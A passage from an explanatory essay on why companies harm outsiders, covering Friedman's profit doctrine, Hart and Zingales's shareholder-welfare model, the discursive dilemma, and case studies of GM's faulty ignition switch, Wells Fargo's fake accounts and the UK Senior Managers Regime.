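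| Why nobody bought the precaution | Would a loyal manager have bought it? | Likely effect of monitoring profit more closely |
|---|---|---|
| The manager kept the money | Yes | Less harm |
| The owners preferred to save the money | No | The same harm or more |
| The manager wrongly assumed that the owners wanted only profit | Only if he learned what they wanted | The same harm or more |

The last row depends on what the owners monitor. An auditor who checked whether the manager was doing what the owners actually wanted would help the neighbours. But profit is far easier to check, and a manager whose bonus depends on it learns to ignore everything else the owners care about.

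### Friedman's argument

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of running companies for profit. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he argues that an executive is the owners' employee and so should run the business as they want. That will generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". People who set up a company to run a hospital want something other than profit, and their manager should provide it.

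Friedman argues that an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money. The money comes from shareholders if profits fall, from customers if prices rise, and from employees if wages fall. Any of them could have given their own money to the cause. Friedman says the executive is in effect imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, though nobody elected him to do either.

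An executive who spends other people's money on social goals may spend it badly. Friedman's example is an executive who holds down prices to fight inflation. He may be good at running a company without knowing whether this will reduce inflation, shift spending elsewhere or cause shortages. And if profits suffer, the shareholders may replace him.

Friedman did not object to a sole proprietor giving up profit for a cause, because the proprietor was spending mostly his own money. He did object to shareholder campaigns, such as one then under way at General Motors, because activists who won would make other shareholders contribute against their will.

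This is a good argument against letting executives choose causes for everyone else. But concluding that companies should aim only at profit requires two further assumptions.

One is that people can separate doing good from making money. This holds for charity, because if a company pays out £10 million in dividends instead of giving it to a wildlife fund, shareholders who like the fund can donate their part. But the depot's owners cannot protect the neighbours with the dividend they receive because the company skipped the precaution, since only the company can fit equipment to its own tank. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. Shareholders who object could spend their dividends on campaigns for gun control, but it might be much cheaper for Walmart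 to stop selling the magazines.

The other assumption is that government deals with externalities. If it charged companies for all the damage they did, owners who cared only about money would avoid any damage that cost them more than it earned them. Hart and Zingales doubt that governments come close to this. Some aims are hard to write into a rule, such as treating workers with dignity, and some problems, such as climate change, need many governments to act together.

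Friedman anticipated this objection and replied that people who say politics is too slow have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and are trying to get their way undemocratically. His reply has some force when a majority has considered a rule and rejected it, but less when the people harmed live in another country and have no vote on it. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, add that keeping a harmful product on sale is not neutral between shareholders either, since it taxes those who object to the harm if giving up profit taxes those who want money.

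### Why a shareholder might vote for less profit

Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that a company should serve its shareholders. But the shareholders, or the savers whose money a fund invests, are ordinary people. Some of them pay extra for electric cars or fair trade coffee, and might want their companies to make similar sacrifices. Hart and Zingales built a model to find out whether those wishes would influence the board.

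Suppose a company has a million shares and must choose between a clean process and a dirty one. The dirty process makes more profit but damages the property of people who own no shares. The table gives the figures in millions of pounds, so they are also pounds per share.

| Process | Profit | Damage to others | Social surplus (profit minus damage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Dirty | 100 | 30 | 70 |

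Let λ be the weight that a shareholder puts on the social surplus when she feels responsible for a decision. It is 0 for someone who cares only about her own money and 1 for someone who counts damage to others in full. The rest of her weight, 1 − λ, goes on profit. For each share she owns, she values the two processes at

clean: (1 − λ) × 90 + λ × 90 = 90

dirty: (1 − λ) × 100 + λ × 70 = 100 − 30λ.

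She votes for the clean process if 90 is greater than 100 − 30λ, that is, if λ is greater than 1/3. In general, λ must exceed the profit given up divided by the damage avoided. The number of shares she owns makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides of the inequality.

Friedman's conclusion about charity is a special case. If the company could give up £10 million of profit to do exactly £10 million of good, the threshold would be 10/10, or 1, and even the most public-spirited shareholder would see no advantage in having the company do it.

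The threshold of one third rests on Hart and Zingales's assumption that someone with 1 percent of the shares feels responsible for 1 percent of the damage. In their 2022 paper with Eleonora Broccardo, they instead assume that she considers everyone the decision affects. The clean process would cost her £0.1 million, save outsiders £30 million and cost the other shareholders £9.9 million, so the net gain to others would be £20.1 million. She would then vote for it if λ were greater than 0.1/20.1, or about 0.005. A clean policy therefore needs fairly public-spirited shareholders under the first assumption, but only shareholders who care very slightly about strangers under the second.

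### Why the same shareholder sells to a polluter

Suppose most shareholders have a λ of 1/2, and the board, knowing this, plans to use the clean process. Each share is worth £90. A bidder who cares only about money sees that the company would be worth £100 a share if it used the dirty process. He offers £96 for any share, whether or not he gets a majority. He also announces that if he gets a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders out at £92.

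A small shareholder can sell or hold on:

| | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| She sells | £96, and she can buy back at £90 | £96 |
| She holds on | A share worth £90 | £92 |

She does better by selling in both cases. Her conscience would stop her only if she felt responsible for what the bidder did next, and her few shares will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds. In a vote, she would have counted the damage at £15 a share (half of £30), which is more than the £10 of extra profit. If there is one chance in 10,000 that her shares decide the bid, she counts the damage at less than a penny a share, while selling gains her at least £4.

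She should reason differently about a vote, even though a single vote, like a single sale, rarely decides anything. When she sells, she receives the money whatever the other shareholders do. But a vote for the dirty process brings her extra profit, and does damage, only if it is the deciding vote, so she may as well vote as if it were.

Everyone else reasons as she does, so the bid succeeds. The bidder makes £4 a share, and the company goes dirty even though most of its shareholders would have voted against it.

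A board that intends to avoid the dirty process can foresee a takeover. While its shares trade at £90, a bidder can profit by buying the company and changing the policy, and will probably replace the directors too. If the board adopts the dirty process first, the shares rise to £100 and the bidder has nothing to gain. Directors who dislike the pollution may conclude that it will happen with or without them. Hart and Zingales call this tendency of public companies to drop their owners' social aims "amoral drift". They cite an earlier account by Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers, in which a hostile bidder profits by breaking informal promises that former managers had made to employees. Shareholders who wanted those promises kept might still have sold their shares.

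### Why decent buyers do not reverse it

A rich person could also buy a dirty company and clean it up, but he would lose money. Shares in the dirty company trade at £100, and nobody will sell to him for less, because US law does not let a buyer force out the remaining shareholders for less than the price before the bid. Once he has cleaned up the company, his shares are worth £90, so he has lost £10 million. Anyone else who cares about the damage would rather he paid than pay themselves.

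Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for what they themselves do. This rules out a generous person who thinks the £10 million well spent because it would prevent £30 million of damage. In their example, a woman picks up litter she has dropped but walks past litter that someone else has dropped. She would vote to clean up a company she partly owned, but would not buy a dirty company in order to clean it. They also assume that she gets no lasting satisfaction from having done right.

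They offer some evidence that people avoid moral choices. In one experiment, half the subjects preferred to avoid having to decide whether to share their winnings. In another, between 10 and 25 percent of households did not answer the door after being warned that a fundraiser might call. These results fit the assumption, but avoiding a fundraiser is quite different from considering a takeover as an investor. Another economist, David Baron, assumed instead that people enjoy doing good, and found that public-spirited bidders would buy dirty companies and clean them up.

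Hart and Zingales also tried other moral rules. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, feels as guilty about damage she fails to prevent as about damage she causes. But if her guilt is proportional to her shares, she will take over the dirty company only if she already owns a large part of it. With the figures above, someone with a λ of 1 would need to own more than a third.

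A follower of Kant asks instead what would happen if everyone acted as she did. She compares the £6 a share she would gain by selling (£96 less £90) with the full damage weighted by her conscience, λ, and refuses to sell if λ is above 0.2. The takeover would then fail. But Hart and Zingales point out that economists would have few problems left to study if people behaved this way, because nobody would shirk at work or sell an overpriced car.

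### How much of this pressure remains

The paper that presents this model acknowledges that its unrestricted takeover market is "a thing of the past" in the United States. Court decisions have made it hard to offer a much lower price to shareholders who hold out. Many companies can also use a poison pill, a defence that makes it ruinously expensive to buy a large stake without the board's consent. In practice, the bidder must first win a shareholder vote, in which public-spirited shareholders can vote no. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and then campaign to change the board, also need other shareholders' votes.

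A simpler reason the drift may continue is that directors and fund managers believe they have a duty to seek the highest financial return. When Friedman wrote, households owned about 80 percent of the shares in US public companies. By 2017 they owned 27 percent, and institutions such as pension and mutual funds owned 60 percent. Hart and Zingales looked at the voting guidelines of the five largest mutual fund families in 2022. Four promised to pursue economic value, and only Fidelity referred to shareholders' interests in general. Federal law also requires private pension plans to seek "benefits" for their members, which the Supreme Court held in 2014 to mean financial benefits.

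A saver may therefore care about pollution while her pension fund votes its shares as if she did not. This can happen without anyone at the fund being callous. Its managers may believe the law gives them no choice, or worry that if they consider other aims, they will be imposing their own.

If owners' wishes get lost in this way, companies with one or a few owners should behave differently from those with thousands. Hart and Zingales cite a study that found that private companies limit pollution more than listed ones, and another that found that privately held wineries gave up some profit to serve their owners' tastes. The effects of the *Bestfoods* ruling were also larger at plants with listed parents. These findings fit the theory, but they do not show that amoral drift was the cause, because listed companies also differ from private ones in their size, their access to money and how closely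 the public watches them. An owner who lives near her factory also has a selfish reason to keep it clean.

### What the law requires

People who say that US law compels companies to maximise profit usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford wanted every American to be able to afford a car, and kept back profits that could have been paid as dividends. The Dodge brothers, who were shareholders, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors can choose how to pursue that end but cannot change it. It ordered the company to pay a large dividend, but let Ford go ahead with his plans to expand the business, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

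The Delaware Court of Chancery took a similar view in *eBay v. Newmark* in 2010. The founders of craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, had sold a stake to eBay and then used a poison pill to try to protect the company's public-service culture from eBay. The court struck down the pill. It held that directors who choose a for-profit corporate form must act "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders".

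In both cases, the people in charge had openly put another aim ahead of the shareholders' financial interests. Most directors never have to defend such a choice, because under the business judgment rule, courts presume that a board acted in the company's best interests unless someone proves otherwise, for example by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest. A board that wants to fit a filter can say that the filter will protect the company's reputation, and a judge will rarely disagree.

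The rules are stricter when someone is trying to buy the company. Kuipers describes two Delaware cases from the 1980s. In *Unocal*, the court let a board resist a bid that threatened the company and consider the bid's effect on employees, customers, creditors and the community. In *Revlon*, the court held that once a sale is inevitable, the board must get the highest price for the shareholders. Directors could not then choose a cleaner bidder at £95 over a dirtier one at £96 because it was cleaner.

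Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires directors to put shareholders first. Lynn Stout, a law professor, argued in 2008 that *Dodge v. Ford* was an oddity with little relevance to modern companies, and that directors are in practice free to serve other interests. Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, argued in *The Dangers of Denial* (2015) that directors in Delaware may look after workers or the environment only as a means of benefiting shareholders, and that people who hope for better corporate behaviour should not pretend otherwise. He accepted that the business judgment rule makes this duty hard to enforce, but said the rule does not remove it.

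They disagree more about what the duty is than about what a court would do, since both expect judges to leave most decisions alone. A director who asks whether she could be sued successfully for buying this filter will nearly always hear that she could not, but Strine may still tell her that her job requires the filter to pay for itself eventually.

Hart and Zingales object to this arrangement because it "requires managers to lie". If Costco's managers wanted to stop using antibiotics in chickens to slow the spread of drug-resistant infections, they could do so safely as long as they claimed that it would be profitable in the long run. They could not honestly ask shareholders whether they would accept a lower return. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law, allows managers to consider ethics but does not require them to, so a chief executive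 could ignore the shareholders even if all of them wanted less plastic in the sea.

Managers can also do harm because they misunderstand the law. Martin Shkreli, who ran the drug company Turing, raised the price of Daraprim fifty-fold and said that Delaware law required him to maximise his shareholders' return. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, because he could have kept the old price to protect the company's reputation without fear of being sued. It is hard to know whether Shkreli believed what he said, but more conscientious managers could believe it and do harm that the law doesn't require and their shareholders didn't ask for.

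### Letting shareholders vote

Hart and Zingales would have boards put questions like these to the shareholders. In the example above, the company would stay clean if people with a λ above 1/3 held more than half of the votes. Unlike a takeover, a vote works equally well whether shareholders prefer the clean process or the dirty one. If most of them care mainly about money, the dirty process wins, and Friedman would have no reason to object.

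The main alternative for a shareholder with a conscience is to sell. Hart and Zingales argue that this does little good, because investors who care less will buy the shares as soon as they become slightly cheaper. If the price did stay down, the company would end up owned by the people least likely to restrain it. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Broccardo, Hart and Zingales formally compared voting with "exit", which covers both selling shares and boycotting products. They found that voting is generally better at making companies behave responsibly, provided that most investors care at least a little about others and spread their money widely. Spreading it matters because someone with a tiny stake in each company loses very little when one of them gives up some profit.

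US rules have often kept such questions off the ballot. In 1951 a federal court let Greyhound exclude a shareholder's proposal to desegregate its buses, on the ground that this was not a proper subject for shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, began to allow proposals on significant policy questions in the late 1970s, but companies and shareholders still dispute which questions qualify.

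Shareholders did pass some proposals of this kind in 2021. At ExxonMobil, 64 percent voted for a report on whether the company's lobbying fitted the goals of the Paris climate agreement. At the restaurant chain Wendy's, 95 percent voted to request evidence that its code of conduct protected the workers at its suppliers. These votes give the theory only limited support, because the proposals asked for information, which costs little to provide, and an investor who cared only about money might want to know about the same risks. The votes do not show that a majority would give up £10 of every £100 in profit. Support for environmental and social proposals also fell in later years.

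Shareholder voting also has practical problems. Shareholders could waste a company's time with frivolous proposals, so Hart and Zingales would require each proposal to have the support of perhaps 5 percent of the shares. Few savers want to study hundreds of questions a year, so Hart and Zingales suggest funds that would vote according to a stated policy, such as opposing sales of assault weapons to ordinary citizens. They concede that if shareholders' values differ too much, voting may fail to produce a sensible common policy, and profit alone might then be the best available goal.

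A larger problem is that the neighbours still have no vote and depend on the consciences of shareholders who may live far away and have money at stake. In the model, a company with selfish shareholders can hold a fair vote and continue doing £30 million of damage. Mejia and Bonaldi (2025), in *Maximizing shareholder welfare*, criticise the moral assumptions behind the proposal and argue that any account that puts shareholders at the centre of a company's aims must satisfy further ethical principles to be legitimate.

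Founders who don't trust future shareholders can try to bind the company in advance. Some keep shares with extra votes, as at Google and Facebook, and others leave a controlling stake to a charitable foundation, as at the brewer Carlsberg. They can also write a social purpose into the company's charter, as some AI developers have done by becoming public benefit corporations. Hart and Zingales doubt that courts could enforce such a purpose, since judges rarely second-guess boards even about profit. Protecting a board from shareholders also makes an incompetent board harder to remove.

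### Workers on the board

Another proposal is to give some board seats to people who do not represent shareholders. Germany has done this for decades through codetermination, in which employees elect part of the supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers.

Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied the effects of giving workers seats on company boards in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. In August 1994 the government dropped this requirement for new companies with fewer than 500 employees, but kept it for older ones. Jäger and his colleagues could therefore compare companies founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after.

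The study found that companies with workers on the board built up more capital, such as buildings and machines, and outsourced less. A common fear had been that owners would invest less because workers would use their seats to demand higher pay. But wages did not rise relative to those of similar workers elsewhere, and there was no clear effect on profitability.

This is good evidence that companies can share control with workers without ruining themselves, but much weaker evidence that sharing it would make outsiders safer, because the study measured investment, pay and profit, not pollution or injuries to the public. Workers with a third of the seats can also be outvoted. Their interests may match the neighbours' where a leak would poison both, but if switching to a safer process would close the plant, workers have more to lose than a shareholder with money in fifty companies.

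### Wider duties and self-serving managers

Legislators could instead tell managers to consider everyone the company affects. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made the main case against this in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). Shareholders can judge a manager by profit if he answers only to them. If he also answers to workers, customers, suppliers and the community, he can justify almost anything as a benefit to one of these groups. He becomes harder to remove, but his pay and his job still depend mostly on shareholders, so he has no stronger reason to help the others. Bebchuk and Tallarita also worry that promises of voluntary restraint would make legislators less likely to pass the rules that outsiders need.

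In a later study with Kobi Kastiel, they looked at more than 100 sales of public companies to private equity firms in states that let directors weigh the interests of employees and others. Directors bargained for a higher price for shareholders, and often for benefits to the company's own leaders, but rarely obtained any protection for workers or local communities. They might do more for these groups in ordinary times, because during a sale managers may be about to leave and shareholders are watching the price closely. But workers and local communities are also most at risk when a company changes owner.

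Hart and Zingales share part of this worry. Nobody chooses chief executives for their moral views, and an executive with wide discretion may favour the groups he sees every day. They give the example of managers who stop doing business in Russia because their staff press them to. That may be the right decision, they say, but managers should consult the shareholders first. Staff can also press a manager much more easily than people who live near a plant he has never visited.

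## How a company can do what none of its members wants

When the depot's manager skips a precaution because he thinks the owners want only profit, at least one person in the company thinks the decision is right. The argument's third premise is stranger: an organisation can act on goals or judgments that none of its members would choose.

### A vote with no supporters

The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees who own the company they work for. They could give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. All three agree that they should buy the guard only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and each could bear the loss of pay.

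| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Buy the guard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote only on whether to buy the guard, they reject it unanimously. If the chair instead has them vote on each of the first three questions, each passes by two to one. The chair then applies the rule and the company buys the guard, even though nobody has lied, changed their mind or reasoned badly.

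In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk holding contradictory views, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule its members, even when they all agree.

List and Pettit proved that a cleverer way of counting votes would not solve the problem. They set three conditions. The method must work for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's opinions are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them. It must give every member equal weight. It must also treat every question alike, so that the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question. No method that meets all three conditions can guarantee that the group's opinions will also be complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

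A company therefore has to give something up. Its members can try to reach agreement through discussion, though they may fail. They can let one person or a small group decide, as shareholders do when they leave decisions to directors. Or they can settle some questions first and let those answers determine the rest, as the chair did with the guard.

Pettit concludes that a group which keeps its judgments consistent in this way is an agent in its own right, which he calls a group agent, because nobody can work out its view on a question just by asking its members that question. He does not think the group is conscious, or that anything other than people and their rules produced the result. Someone who knew all nine answers and the chair's procedure could have predicted the purchase.

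The three employees could also have prevented it. Employee A could have kept her pay rise by voting that the danger was slight, which would have defeated the first question. Or the three could have noticed that they all opposed the guard, and then ignored the procedure. So a group can do what no member favours, but this lasts only if the members value the procedure more than the result or never see the whole table. The second is common in a large company, where safety engineers judge the danger, designers judge the guard and accountants judge the cost.

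The purchase may still have been a good decision. Suppose each employee has a 70 percent chance of being right about each question, independently of the others. If all three conditions for buying the guard hold, the group buys it about 48 percent of the time when it votes question by question, compared with 27 percent when it votes only on the purchase. But voting question by question also makes a wrong purchase more likely. If one of the conditions is false, the group buys the guard about 13 percent of the time instead of 6 percent.

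The same pattern of votes could hurt outsiders. Three directors might agree to sell a pesticide only if it kills the pest, it does not harm farm workers and the factory can contain its waste. If each director doubts a different condition, all three oppose the sale, but each condition passes by two votes to one and the company sells the pesticide.

### Divided work

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, because of a faulty ignition switch. The key turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving. This disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. A compensation fund set up by GM accepted claims for 124 deaths.

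GM's board hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. His team interviewed over 230 witnesses. He summarised the findings for the US Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014).

A single engineer had approved the switch, although it was far below GM's specification. Colleagues who investigated complaints in 2004 and 2005 knew that the cars could stall, but did not understand that the airbags would then fail. They therefore did not treat the stalling as a safety problem, and a series of committees debated whether any repair was worth its cost. In terms of the table above, they answered the question about danger wrongly and so decided the matter on cost.

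According to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), GM sent a notice to dealers, but not to car owners, on 28 February 2005 explaining that drivers could turn off the ignition by accident. The notice suggested advising customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. The next day, engineers showed a GM committee two "best solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch. GM had filled this committee with engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that someone would notice if a fault in one part affected another.

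In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number. Investigators could not understand why later cars had far fewer airbag failures when the switch was apparently the same. One of them, John Sprague, guessed that the switch had changed, but the engineer told him in 2009 that it had not, according to *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (MPR News, 2014).

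By then, people outside GM had worked out the problem. In 2007, a team from Indiana University linked the switch to the airbag failures, and so did an outside crash investigator, whose report was in GM's electronic files that year. None of the engineers studying the switch recalled seeing that report before 2014. GM's staff didn't learn that the part had been changed until 2013, when an expert working for a victim's lawyer took old and new switches apart and compared them.

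By 2007, GM's staff and files together held all the information needed to explain the failures. Most of the people involved could have done their own jobs in good faith without anyone combining that information, and the same could happen in a team of AI agents that each handle part of a task. But dividing the work did not cause the engineer's false answer in 2009, which added years to the delay.

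### Bad news on its way up

A board usually learns about a danger through several layers of managers, each of whom has reasons to make the news sound a little better. A manager may want to seem in control, or may think the engineers are exaggerating.

Small adjustments to a warning add up as managers pass it on. Suppose a warning about the depot's 1% yearly chance of a leak passes through four managers, and each reports the risk as a quarter lower than he heard. The board is told the chance is about 0.32%, which cuts the expected harm from £50,000 a year to about £15,800. Even a board that counted all the damage to the neighbours would then reject the £20,000 precaution. Unlimited liability would not help, because the owners would still underestimate the probability of a leak.

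GM trained its staff to soften their language. A 2008 presentation, which the US road safety regulator published in 2014, advised them to write "issue" instead of "problem" and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. The advice on wording may have been meant to protect the company in court, but it also made warnings harder to recognise. Valukas found that top officials, including the chief executive, Mary Barra, had known few details about the switches (Insurance Journal, 2014).

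Bad news can fail to reach managers in large organisations even without limited liability or a profit motive, though both can make people less willing to hear it. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA, a government agency, put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

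### Pay for what can be counted

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) why rewarding one part of a job can damage the rest. Suppose a bank clerk divides her week between selling accounts and giving customers honest advice, which she finds equally tiring, and the bank can count only the accounts. On a fixed salary, she loses nothing by dividing her time as the bank asks. If the bank pays her even a small bonus for each account, she earns more from an hour of selling than from an hour of advice, so she spends the whole week selling.

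If the bank's business would be worthless without honest advice, the bank does best to pay the clerk a fixed wage with no bonus. Economists had usually explained weak bonuses by saying that workers dislike having their pay depend on luck. Holmström and Milgrom's result holds even if the clerk does not mind that risk.

Most jobs are less extreme, and people do some unrewarded work because they like it or take pride in it. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of another hour of selling and B₂ the value of another hour of advice. Let k be the amount of advice, in hours, that the clerk drops for each extra hour she sells. The best bonus is then proportional to

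B₁ − k × B₂,

and it gets smaller if sales depend heavily on luck and the clerk dislikes risk. Suppose an hour of selling is worth £30 to the bank, an hour of advice is worth £50, and the clerk gives up 0.6 hours of advice for every extra hour of selling. The bonus should be zero, because the bank loses £30 of advice for every £30 of sales it gains.

This is a problem within the company, and a sensible employer would try to avoid it. Outsiders face a further problem because B₂ includes only what advice is worth to the bank. If an hour of advice is worth £10 to the bank and another £50 to its customers, the bank gains £24 from each hour that the clerk moves into selling (£30 − 0.6 × £10), but the bank and its customers together lose £6 (£30 − 0.6 × £60). A bank that understood the model would still pay the bonus unless customers could tell good advice from bad and take their business elsewhere.

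Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, hoped to sell eight products to each household and set its branches targets for the number they sold. In September 2016 three public authorities fined it a total of $185 million because employees had been opening accounts without customers' permission. The first estimate was about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications, and the bank later raised the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts. It had dismissed about 5,300 people for such conduct over five years.

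In their 2017 *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, the bank's independent directors blamed the sales targets and the pressure that managers put on staff to meet them. Leaders of the branch business called some of their targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to reach them. When staff cheated, these leaders treated them as individual wrongdoers and did not ask whether the targets were causing the cheating. In 2015 a committee of the board heard that the bank had dismissed about 230 people, a small fraction of the real number.

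Many of the accounts were empty and earned the bank almost nothing. Shareholders had wanted customers to use more of the bank's services, and the number of accounts was a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for this. Unlike most of GM's engineers, the employees who opened the accounts knew they were deceiving someone, but the targets explain why so many did it at once.

### When no one feels decisive

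A witness quoted by GM Authority (2014) described the "GM salute", in which employees crossed their arms and pointed at other people to show that a problem was someone else's. Barra described a "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. The switch had passed through so many committees that Valukas could not identify a decision-maker, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014).

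Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people behave worse when they doubt that their own choice matters. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. Participants watched a video of mice dying in gas before they chose. The mice at stake were healthy, but laboratories had bred them and could not use them, and all would have died without the experiment. Participants learned this only afterwards.

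Of these people, 124 each decided alone about one mouse, and 46.0 percent took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight without seeing one another's choices. Anyone in a group who chose the money received €10, but if even one person did, all eight of the group's mice died. In the groups, 58.6 percent of people took the money, and all of the groups' mice died.

Suppose a participant would feel as bad about killing the mice as about losing €30. If she decided alone, she would refuse the €10. In a group, her refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that, refusing is worth €3 to her on average but costs her €10, so she takes the money. The shareholder who sold to a polluter reasoned the same way, because she too was paid no matter what the others did.

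The participants' beliefs fitted this explanation. Those who thought their choice was unlikely to decide the outcome were much more likely to take the money. But about 18 percent of those who were certain their choice would make no difference still refused it.

The difference between 46.0 and 58.6 percent is only just statistically significant. Falk and colleagues found a larger difference when they replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer: 39.7 percent of people deciding alone kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent of those in groups. When participants repeated the choice, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. In another version, group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices. Once one person had kept the money, nearly everyone after them did too.

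Every mouse in the groups died largely because one willing member out of eight was enough. Even if people in groups had been no more selfish than people alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been under 1%. A company has the same problem if a dangerous project needs only one willing engineer out of eight to sign it off. Most of the engineers could be conscientious and the project would still go ahead.

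As chief financial officer of the energy company Enron, Andrew Fastow helped hide its losses. He later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", but that this did not excuse him. Experiments on this excuse have had mixed results. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports evidence that a clear social norm against an action can limit the excuse's effect. Companies might therefore do more harm where people have not yet agreed what counts as wrong. Unlike the experiment participants in Bonn, employees can also talk to one another before they decide.

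### How goals outlast people

Under company law, a company keeps its capital and debts when its shareholders change. This helps it continue to pursue a goal after the people who chose that goal have left. For example, a new board may have to keep a plant running just to repay the loan used to build it.

Earlier decisions can restrict later ones even without a contract. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut everything else. A board could end up in the same position by voting first to protect the dividend and then to build a new plant, with different directors in the majority each time. If maintenance is the only budget left to cut, the directors may cut it even though none of them would have chosen to run the company that way.

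Written procedures lead people to act on old decisions they had no part in making. If a form requires staff to state the financial return on each safety measure, the company will keep spending less on safety long after the form's author has retired. Kuipers points out that much of a company's knowledge is also in its members' habits, which newcomers learn because they need them to do well there.

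Hiring and dismissal can change who works in a company without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of all applicants to a bank would refuse to mislead a customer. Employees who refuse miss their targets, and 40 percent of them leave each year, compared with 10 percent of those who agree to mislead customers. If the bank fills every vacancy from the same pool of applicants, the share of staff who would refuse eventually falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. Promoting those who meet their targets would make the share even lower among managers.

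Wells Fargo may have tended to lose its more honest employees. The bank's directors reported that staff turnover in the branch business never fell below 30 percent a year between 2011 and 2015. In 2017 a US labour regulator found that the bank had dismissed a manager after he reported suspected fraud, and ordered it to rehire him and pay him about $5.4 million. The bank disputed this. High turnover is common in retail banking, and nobody has shown that the more honest employees were more likely to leave.

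### Whether a new executive can change course

Kuipers thinks a large company's checks and balances usually stop even a chief executive from changing its priorities much. If he is right, replacing the people at the top should make little difference to what the company does.

In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tested whether executives take their habits with them when they change companies. They followed about 500 executives who had each worked for at least two large US companies between 1969 and 1999. After allowing for lasting differences between the companies, they found that individual executives explained a significant part of the variation in how much companies invested, borrowed and spent on buying other businesses. Executives with business degrees, for example, tended to be more aggressive.

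This is good evidence against the idea that executives are interchangeable. But boards choose executives, and a board that wants to borrow more may hire someone known for borrowing. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce examined this in *Managers with and without Style* (2013) by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to company policy, such as death or illness. Policies did not change unusually much after these departures, but they did after departures in which the board had probably wanted a new direction.

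A new executive can therefore change a company, but mostly when the board is already looking for change. Neither study measured pollution, injuries or fraud, and an executive who can double a company's borrowing may be unable to give up profit to protect strangers. Pressure from rivals might prevent it even if the board would allow it.

### Personal liability for senior managers

If harm continues because nobody feels responsible for it, the law can make someone responsible in advance. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame for failures on their watch by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms, is meant to remove both excuses.

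Every senior manager must have a written statement of his responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in his area, regulators can fine or ban him, but they must show that he did not take the steps they could reasonably expect from someone in his position. Legislators first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped this before the regime began. A manager who never asked about a problem can no longer use his ignorance alone as a defence.

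In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, since the firms were answering their own regulator and there were no similar firms outside the regime for comparison. A 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator involved, found that banks were taking the rules seriously but that many could not explain what a breach would look like in their own business.

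Regulators have punished few senior managers under the regime. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers' records to a new computer system in 2018, and many people could not use their accounts for weeks. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them thoroughly enough. The fine gave other managers a reason to question good news passed up to them.

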